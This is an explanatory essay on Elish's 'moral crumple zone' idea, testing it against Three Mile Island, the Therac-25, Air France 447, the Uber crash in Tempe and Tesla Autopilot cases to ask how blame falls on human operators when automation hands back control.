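# Moral crumple zones: blaming operators when automation hands back control too late

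## What Elish's argument claims

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for pilots, power-plant operators and drivers who supervise machines that do most of the work. An autopilot flies most of a long airline flight, and a reactor's control system can start emergency pumps before anyone in the control room has reacted, but a person still has to watch and step in when something goes wrong. Elish claims that after an accident, reporters, investigators and courts tend to blame the person nearest the machine.

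Elish (2019) wrote in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system. A case fits this definition only if the operator had little control and received more blame than that control warrants. A driver who had ample warning and ignored it does not fit, because the driver is at fault.

Elish takes the term from the front of a car, which engineers design to fold up in a collision so that the metal takes the force instead of the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. The people who designed, sold and certified the system benefit too, since nobody looks past the operator to them. Elish allows that this may happen by accident or by intention. She insists that the term means more than "scapegoat", because others pick out a scapegoat, while a crumple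 zone comes from the way the system is set up. That setup makes the machine look faultless and the operator look like its one faulty part. She accepts that operators can be at fault, and says outright that those at Three Mile Island, one of her main cases, made the accident worse, but she objects that the story leaves out everyone else involved.

### Where the idea came from: autopilots in court

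The argument grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a study of autopilot lawsuits by Elish and Hwang (2015). They used an older phrase, "liability sponge", for an operator who takes on the liability for actions that many people and devices shared. From 1914 onwards, American newspapers had hailed automatic flight controls as the end of human error. In 1947, a military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under the control of punched cards while most of the crew played cards and read. Elish and Hwang found that the courts mostly fitted the autopilot into existing law and left responsibility where it had been, although one would expect the makers of machines that did the flying to answer for crashes.

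The court cases vary more than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. In *Klein v. United States* (1975) a small aeroplane crashed in the wake of a jetliner, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court found that the cause was the pilot's decision to leave the autopilot off and his misuse of other instruments. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally knocked off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual warned about the switch. But in *Nelson v. American Airlines*, where an autopilot malfunction threw a passenger about the cabin, a California appeal court held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In a suit against Piper Aircraft, a federal appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, on evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned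 just when it had to disengage. Elish and Hwang note that such evidence is rare because a crash usually destroys it.

These cases support a narrower conclusion than that pilots are held liable. Manufacturers seldom lost, but the defendant was typically the airline, and pilots mattered mainly because a finding of pilot error cleared someone else of liability. Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed. They give no count of verdicts, and they rely on two aviation lawyers for the claim that plaintiffs now hardly ever win against an autopilot maker.

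Elish and Hwang's evidence from regulation is stronger. One US federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Under 2011 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for smaller aircraft, an autopilot has to leave the pilot three seconds to begin correcting a malfunction during climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. As the FAA worded it, the count begins once the pilot has recognised the fault, so it excludes the time spent noticing it. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

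Elish based the most specific step of her 2019 argument on the rule that an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as the pilot gets the specified time to take over. If the autopilot disconnects and the pilot gets that time but fails to make sense of the situation, the autopilot has still met its certification requirements. No certificate covers the interaction between software and pilot, so on paper the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. Elish applied this to Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

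### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, lost its normal flow of cooling water and shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, also as designed, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. The emergency injection pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back. Part of the core melted.

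The information available to the operators explains most of this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a panel that President Carter appointed under the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the light for the relief valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments ran off their scales, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and jammed. The operators trusted the gauge for the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling loop. The level was high, so they concluded that the system had too much water in it, which their training had taught them to prevent. They throttled the pumps from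 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

Others had foreseen the mistake. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators there interfered with the injection pumps for the same reason. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9 per cent power, and no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote an internal memorandum 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident urging clear instructions to operators. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised a similar warning in January 1978, but no utility heard about either. An operator at Three Mile Island also complained to his superiors about the control room in 1978, and the utility changed nothing.

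The press blamed the operators first. Elish quotes a *Los Angeles Times* front page from two weeks after the accident, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and an Associated Press story about the NRC's findings that mentioned the control room's design only at the end. That summer, *Time* reported on a further inquiry by NRC staff under the headline "Human error is to blame". The magazine contrasted this with a film by Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, which attributed the accident to equipment, ambiguous instruments and operators. The utility may have had its own reasons for spreading the blame, since it had trained the operators and bought the reactor from another company.

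Elish's use of the Kemeny report is the weakest part of her account. She quotes its statement that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures" as a sign that even the official inquiry contrasted faulty people with sound machinery. But in the next sentence, which she leaves out, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island says it means the operators, the management of the key organisations, and the regulator. The Commission had already explained that by "people-related" problems it meant more than the shortcomings of individuals. Other investigations had concluded that "operator error" was the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on, but wrote that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes". Its list of causes began with deficient training and confusing procedures.

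The Commission distinguished between who made the decisive mistake and who was responsible for making that mistake likely, which the headlines had conflated. It faulted the operators for the mistake itself, finding that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had not throttled the pumps. Elish's thesis holds for the newspapers of 1979 and much of the later retelling, but the most authoritative inquiry into her leading case mostly did what she asks for.

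### The Therac-25

Elish also describes a case in which no crumple zone formed, that of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Elish describes a fault in which a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, and the machine delivered radiation while its screen indicated that it had not. The technician then treated the patient again. Leveson and Turner attribute the overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's practices, with operator error as an occasional contributor.

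When the *New York Times* reported the story in June 1986, its headline described a computer mistake, although it would have been easy to blame the technicians, since somebody had pressed the key that resumed treatment. Lecture slides from the Hebrew University show that the technicians dealt with cryptic messages such as "malfunction 54" and up to 40 interruptions in a day, and could resume treatment with a single key, "p" for proceed. A patient filed the first lawsuit in November 1985, according to a timeline from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, against the manufacturer and the treatment centre. That same month, the Canadian regulator asked the manufacturer to make malfunctions end the treatment, with no option to proceed at one keystroke.

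### When a crumple zone forms

Elish draws three conditions from the comparison. The first is publicity. Crumple zones form in the immediate aftermath of a highly visible accident, before anybody has investigated. The Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly, and she argues that months of inquiry had already put the fault on the manufacturer by the time the press reported them. She writes that nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the news, but the newspaper story she cites appeared about one year after the first accident in Leveson and Turner's list. The inquiries had not got very far by then either. The overdoses went on for another seven months, and at one hospital, in Yakima, Washington, nobody acknowledged a machine malfunction until investigators had understood later accidents. The delay probably did protect the technicians' reputations.

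Her next condition concerns how much the operator knew and could do. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of the fault except patients who complained of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information, or the authority, to correct it. The Air France pilots had enough information to react but, on Elish's account, the system had left them badly prepared to use it. So blame becomes more plausible the more an operator could in principle have done. Operators with partial knowledge are easier to blame than those with none, because people can later point to a gauge that the operator should have believed.

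The last condition is whether the system did what its designers meant it to do. The Therac-25 did not, so people could blame the defect. At Three Mile Island and in the Air France 447 crash, Elish says, the system performed as designed and the accident happened anyway. This needs a generous reading, since a relief valve that jams open is not performing as designed, but the automation at Three Mile Island did shut down the reactor and start the pumps as specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from Three Mile Island, the Therac-25 and other disasters, says that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended. When investigators look for a broken part and find none, they are left with the operator to blame.

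Elish drew these conditions from only three accidents, two that fit her thesis and one that does not, so other explanations remain possible. For example, a software fault that engineers can demonstrate may be enough to clear an operator, regardless of the timing of the news.

### What the argument leaves out

Elish's 2019 article is about how the public perceives blame, mainly in the United States, and she puts theories of legal liability outside its scope. She thinks these perceptions influence law through press coverage, official accident reports and the metaphors that judges use for new machines, but she does not trace any verdict to press coverage. She does not oppose automation, and she notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer.

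The article also doesn't discuss weapons, though an earlier version did, or was meant to. *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the University of Miami School of Law's notice for her April 2016 conference talk, lists automated warfare alongside aviation and nuclear energy as a source of historical cases. The 2019 article replaces the military case with self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Anyone who applies the idea to a missile battery is therefore extending it and has to show that it fits.

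Elish suggests that drivers who rear-ended Google's cautious test cars may also have been moral crumple zones, because the cars behaved in ways other motorists did not expect. She gives no evidence about any particular collision. Including these drivers stretches the concept, because they were not operating the system, and if they count, nearly anybody who collides with a machine might.

### Blaming the wrong person, or having nobody to blame

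Philosophers and lawyers who write about autonomous weapons have mostly worried about a different problem, the responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits the philosopher Robert Sparrow with the fullest statement of this worry. His 2007 paper *Killer Robots* objects to such weapons because nobody can appropriately be punished for what the weapons do. Scherer makes a legal version of the argument on the blog *Law and AI*. A commander is legally responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known about it. This is harder to prove the more freely a weapon acts, and it is quite possible that no human would be legally responsible even for a grave act.

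Elish, by contrast, objects that the wrong person gets blamed. Both accounts can still describe the same accident. She writes that operators may fill "the gaps in accountability" that new systems open. If so, fear of a gap can produce a crumple zone, because an institution that wants someone to answer for a machine can assign a person to oversee it, and that person can then be blamed whether or not they could have changed the outcome.

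Elish and Hwang doubted that there were real gaps in responsibility. They saw a computer program as an extension of the engineers who made it, so there is always a human actor, and the task is to find the right ones. This is easy to accept for Three Mile Island, where an engineer had described the danger in writing a year earlier. It is harder to accept when a machine does something its designers could not reasonably have foreseen, because a critic who clears the operator may have nobody else to hold responsible.

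### Handback, consent and veto

An operator's exposure to blame depends on the job the system leaves them. Elish uses a scale of automation running from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything alone, and three levels in between matter here.

A handback is the moment when automation stops doing a task and a person must take it over. A handback requirement is a rule or specification for when a system must return control to an operator or ask for the operator's decision. In a consent role, the machine proposes an action and acts only after a person approves. Elish's example is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. In a veto role, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time.

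The three arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under consent the action stops, under veto it goes ahead, and after a handback nobody is in control unless the designers have provided a safe default, such as a car that brakes to a halt by itself. Consenting operators are accountable for what they approved, and vetoing operators for what they let pass. By these definitions, the operators at Three Mile Island had a veto and used it wrongly, while the Therac-25's operators had a consent role, but pressing the "p" key had become a reflex. Of Elish's three historical accidents, only the Air France crash involved a handback in the strict sense.

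### Four questions for any case

Whether an accident fits Elish's description depends on facts that the word "control" tends to blur. Four questions bring them out.

- **How much time was there, and how much did the person need?** The time available runs from the first usable warning to the last moment at which action could change the outcome. The takeover time is what a person needs to understand the situation and act effectively. "Usable" matters, because a light that reports the wrong thing does not start the clock. At Three Mile Island the operators had far longer than a few seconds, and what they lacked was a reading they could trust.
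- **What did the system show?** This means the display as it looked to the operator at the time, including false or missing readings and the number of alarms competing for attention. What investigators reconstruct later from data recorders is a different picture.
- **Whom did people blame, and who did the blaming?** A headline, an accident report, a prosecutor's charge and an employer's dismissal have very different consequences, and they can contradict each other, as the newspapers and the Commission did in 1979.
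- **What would have happened without the person?** Elish does not put this question, and it decides whether a handback requirement serves safety or mainly gives others legal cover, meaning that it moves responsibility away from those who designed, bought or ordered the system. At Three Mile Island the core would have survived if nobody had touched the pumps. One accident cannot settle the matter, though, since the occasions on which an operator caught a fault in time leave no wreck and seldom make the news.

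## Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected when the aircraft lost its speed readings, and the pilots who took over put it into a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Pilots learn early in training to recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the pilot flying held the nose up for most of the next four minutes.

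### From the handback to the impact

The times and angles here come from the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. The BEA wrote it once it had data from the flight recorders, which had lain on the seabed for 23 months.

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC, while the co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. That co-pilot was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, compared with 4,479 for the co-pilot in the left-hand seat. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his stand-in.

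At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face the airflow, and ice crystals had probably blocked them. The right-hand pilot said "I have the controls". The aircraft rolled eight degrees to the right within two seconds, and he moved the stick left and back, which raised the nose.

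The pilots lost a second safeguard at almost the same moment. In the A330's usual control mode, which Airbus calls normal law, the flight computers prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Without consistent airspeed readings, the computers switched to alternate law, which removes that protection and leaves only a warning. There was little room for error at that altitude, where the wings' angle to the airflow in cruise is normally within about 1.5 degrees of the angle that triggers the stall warning.

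The warning sounded briefly at about 2:10:10, and the left-hand pilot asked what it was. Within seconds both men noticed that the speed readings were wrong. The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. The left-hand pilot told his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

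At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the handback, the stall warning began again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up further. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was about 6 degrees when the warning began, 16 at the top of the climb, and more than 40 soon after the captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

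The stall warning then stopped. It depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, which need a minimum of airflow, so Airbus had designed the computers to discard their readings whenever all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the right action, but when the pilot flying did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling back, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped. This happened just as the captain was trying to work out what had happened. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the handback.

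Elish tells much the same story, with some errors. She puts the icing about an hour and a half into the flight, but by the BEA's times it came after three hours and 41 minutes. She also says the extreme angle itself silenced the stall warning, whereas the BEA traced the silence to the 60-knot rule. This matters to her argument because the rule was a design choice, meant to prevent false alarms, and the BEA suggested that a permanent warning might be better. Finally, she describes normal law as the autopilot overruling the pilot, but the two are separate, and a pilot can fly by hand with the stall protection intact. Flight 447 lost both the autopilot and normal law within seconds, and the BEA thought the pilot flying may not have understood what losing normal law meant.

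### Whether time was the problem

The fall lasted four minutes, much longer than the one to three seconds in the FAA's autopilot guidance, but for most of it the crew could probably do nothing to recover the aircraft. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned, 97 seconds after the autopilot handed back control. The Paris Court of Appeal, citing experts, later wrote that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when he returned. On the BEA's view, the crew had about a minute and a half to recover, and the continuous stall warning sounded only during the last 50 seconds or so of that time.

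Even 50 seconds was far more than the rules assumed. The BEA put the expected response to a stall warning at a few seconds. Nobody can give a takeover time for this crew, because they never understood that the aircraft had stalled. More seconds would have helped only if the cockpit had told them something new, and it told them very little:

- The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.
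- That screen gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.
- The flight director, a pair of bars that cue the pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times. It was cueing a slight climb when the long stall warning began.
- An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.
- No instrument displayed the angle of attack.

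Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Air France's lawyer, Pascal Weil, told the appeal court that the company could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

The BEA found that in earlier cases of lost airspeed readings in cruise, the pilots never used the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all those who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. This supports Elish's argument, since the system relied on a reaction that ordinary crews did not have. But those crews stayed close to their flight paths. The BEA found it fairly easy to understand the Flight 447 pilot's first sharp pull on the stick as a startled reaction, but much harder to understand why he kept pulling.

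The crew did not need to do much. Blocked probes usually clear within a minute or two, and on this flight the left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 at most. Alternate law roughly maintains level flight if the pilot leaves the nose alone. Somebody still had to keep the wings level and restore the thrust, which had locked at a setting too low for cruise, so the aircraft would not have stayed safe for long with nobody flying it. A pilot who held the nose and the thrust steady for a minute would probably have avoided the crash. Pilots do rescue flights, but on this one the handback made things worse. The main reason was what the crew knew and had practised, so a rule guaranteeing them another ten seconds would have changed nothing.

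### The pilot as an assumption in the certificate

By Elish's argument about certification, the autopilot counts as having worked correctly on this flight, and only the pilots as having failed. But the American rules she cites fit the case badly. FAA circular AC 23-17C, the source of the three-second figure, covers smaller aircraft, and the A330 was a large airliner certified by European authorities. The federal pilot-in-command rule, 14 CFR 91.3, would have made the captain responsible, and he was resting when the autopilot disconnected. Both rules illustrate an attitude among regulators, but neither was used to decide anything about Flight 447.

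The BEA provides better evidence for Elish's conclusion. Certification ranks each possible failure by severity, and Airbus and the regulators ranked a total loss of airspeed information as "major", a step below "hazardous". They assumed that the pilots would keep control of the flight path, recognise the problem and apply the right procedure. The European regulator, EASA, assumed that crews had basic handling skills and suitable training, but nobody had defined a way to check whether a training programme was adequate. An official evaluation of the A330 in 2004 had found no need for specific training on such failures. So Elish is not quite right that certification ignored the interaction between pilot and machine, since it included an untested assumption about how pilots would respond.

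The assumption also slowed the replacement of the probes. In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer type, saying it coped better with severe icing, but a revised bulletin in November 2008 dropped that claim. EASA reviewed the icing incidents and confirmed that the failure was serious, but decided not to make the new probes compulsory. The BEA found that Airbus, the airline and the authorities all considered the risk under control because a procedure for pilots existed, even though incidents showed that pilots did not use it. Air France fitted the new probes to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

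### Who took the blame

The BEA's investigators wrote at the front of their report that they do not apportion blame, but the report was easy to read as a verdict on the pilots. They summed up the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the faulty speed readings, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. The explanations come only after that, and include the training, the missing message and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

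Elish says that American news outlets led with the pilots when the BEA's final report came out in July 2012. Her example is a single CNN story, which cannot show how typical that emphasis was. The story said the pilots "did not know how to react" and mentioned the overdue replacement of the probes only in its second half. But its phrase about a "total loss of cognitive control" came almost word for word from the BEA's conclusions. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), a trade-press story published the same day as the report, put the iced probes first and the pilots' inputs after them.

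Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in August 2019, but a chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal reversed them in May 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter, according to the court's list of key dates (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial court acquitted both on 17 April 2023. It found acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at that trial, but they appealed ten days after the verdict and asked for convictions at the second trial in autumn 2025.

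On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum, plus the costs of the proceedings. Reuters put the fine at a few minutes of either company's revenue, in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The court's reasoning is public in outline, through the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of the faults it found. It held four against Airbus:

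- Airbus should have added a message explaining the origin of the failure, to appear within the first seconds, once incidents had affected all three probes.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had underrated the failure by keeping it at "major". This left EASA unable to order corrective action, and a "hazardous" ranking would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft.
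- Through silence and delay, it had failed to inform the airlines properly.

Air France's two faults were inadequate training and a poor response to the icing incidents that its crews had reported in 2008 and 2009. The judges held that each fault had certainly contributed to the deaths, though indirectly.

News agencies quoted the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The judges are more measured in the published list of faults, where they reject the defence that only the pilots' errors caused the crash. Rejecting that defence does not imply that the errors were irrelevant. If the judgment does mean "solely", it goes further than the BEA's account supports, because the pilots' inputs caused the stall.

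The convictions are not final. Airbus (2026) announced on the day of the judgment that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and Air France also said it would appeal. A lawyer for the families, Alain Jakubowicz, told Reuters that another full retrial was possible if that court found fault with the ruling.

The judgment is less of a counterexample to Elish than it first appears, because the manufacturer and the airline had the protection of a moral crumple zone for 17 years before they were convicted. No one else was convicted, and prosecutors could not charge the dead pilots. The companies argued that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causation between any corporate negligence and the deaths, and the 2023 acquittal also depended on causation. Pilot error had protected companies in the same way in the older autopilot lawsuits that Elish and Hwang studied.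 Much of what the appeal judges held against the companies, including the missing message and the poor training, had been in the BEA's report since 2012. The appeal judges seem to have differed from the trial court mainly about causation.

SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), a statement from the French airline pilots' union, welcomed the decision, and Daniele Lamy, who heads the victims' association, said the pilots had been "rehabilitated". One would expect such reactions when blame is lifted from operators who had served as a moral crumple zone. But the case fits only part of Elish's definition. The pilots received more blame than they deserved, at least in some of the press and in the companies' defence, but they had full authority over the controls. They had "little control" only in the sense that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

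### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle of attack. A false reading made it do so repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed, and that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS commands without simulating the other alerts a failed sensor would set off. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Unlike on Flight 447, the response time itself mattered, because MCAS could keep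 pushing the nose down while the pilots worked out what was wrong.

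## The Uber crash in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot

A person supervising a self-driving car has far less time to react than an airliner's crew at cruising height. The crew of Flight 447 had about a minute and a half to save the aircraft, while the driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had two to four seconds to avoid killing a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018 the car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system, hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee supervising the system from the driver's seat, was looking down until about a second before the impact. Five years later she pleaded guilty to a crime over the death, but Uber was never charged.

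### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage for its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
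| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
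| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its past movement, but it discarded the past movement whenever it reclassified the object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers routinely encountered them and trained for them. So it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

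The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph after the one-second delay that Uber called "action suppression". If only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited a second to check that the hazard was real, unless the driver took over first. Uber wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms. No signal told the driver that the second had begun. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

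The design left the emergency to Vasquez 1.2 seconds before impact, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act usefully on it. About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, the system had disengaged with an alarm, and Vasquez had taken control three seconds later. That was a single response in a calmer situation, but it took 15 times as long as she had between the alarm and the crash.

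The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The standard equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no help from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but when the British testing body Thatcham Research re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed sharply. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency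 and ran both systems together.

The NTSB did not count Vasquez's time to react from the late alarm, because she could have seen Herzberg for herself. Street lights lit the road, and Herzberg was in plain view when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. An attentive driver could have stopped short of her by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate looks cautious, because at the braking force the investigators used, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. A driver could have braked somewhat later and still missed her, but Vasquez looked up too late even for that.

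Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which drivers logged unusual events, but its records showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

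### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had worked with Uber before, so the office passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". She returned the case to Maricopa County, where Vasquez was the remaining suspect, because she said clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest.

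The NTSB adopted its report eight months after the letter. The investigators found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of her phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to do enough to keep them alert as contributing causes, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". They also cited Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, for crossing where she did, and Arizona for lax supervision of testing. Like the French investigators of Flight 447, they said they did not intend to assign blame but listed the operator's failure first.

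Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her felony conviction can become a misdemeanour if she completes probation. NHPR quoted the prosecutor as saying that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame and that such a crash was bound to happen.

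He had much evidence for that. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then merged the jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine of them. It never caught Vasquez, and gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

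Her presence also exempted Uber from a requirement in Arizona's rules. An order the governor had signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a safe condition by themselves if the system failed. The requirement was weak because Arizona had no process for checking these statements, but the rule still accepted a person in the seat as a substitute for the car's ability to make itself safe.

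### Autopilot's last second

Tesla's Autopilot, a feature of customer-owned cars, steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Teslas that had run into emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covered 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles and found that, on average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

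The finding fed a suspicion that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off just before impact so that the driver would be in control and at fault. NHTSA did not say this, and it did not explain why the system disengaged. Software that disengages when it can no longer handle the road ahead would produce the same figure. Disengaging also would not have hidden Autopilot's involvement from NHTSA, which counted all 16 as Autopilot crashes. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* pointed out that since 2021 the regulator has also required carmakers to report any crash in which such a system was active within 30 seconds of impact. The average time to impact does not show why Tesla's engineers chose that behaviour, so it cannot establish intent.

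The figure does show that these handbacks were worthless as warnings, because a driver who depended on Autopilot to signal when it needed help had less than a second to respond. But as in Tempe, the drivers could have seen the danger much earlier. Where video existed, the stopped vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the final minute, and four of those nine gave none at all. The cars checked attention by sensing hands on the wheel, and by that test most of these drivers were doing what Tesla asked.

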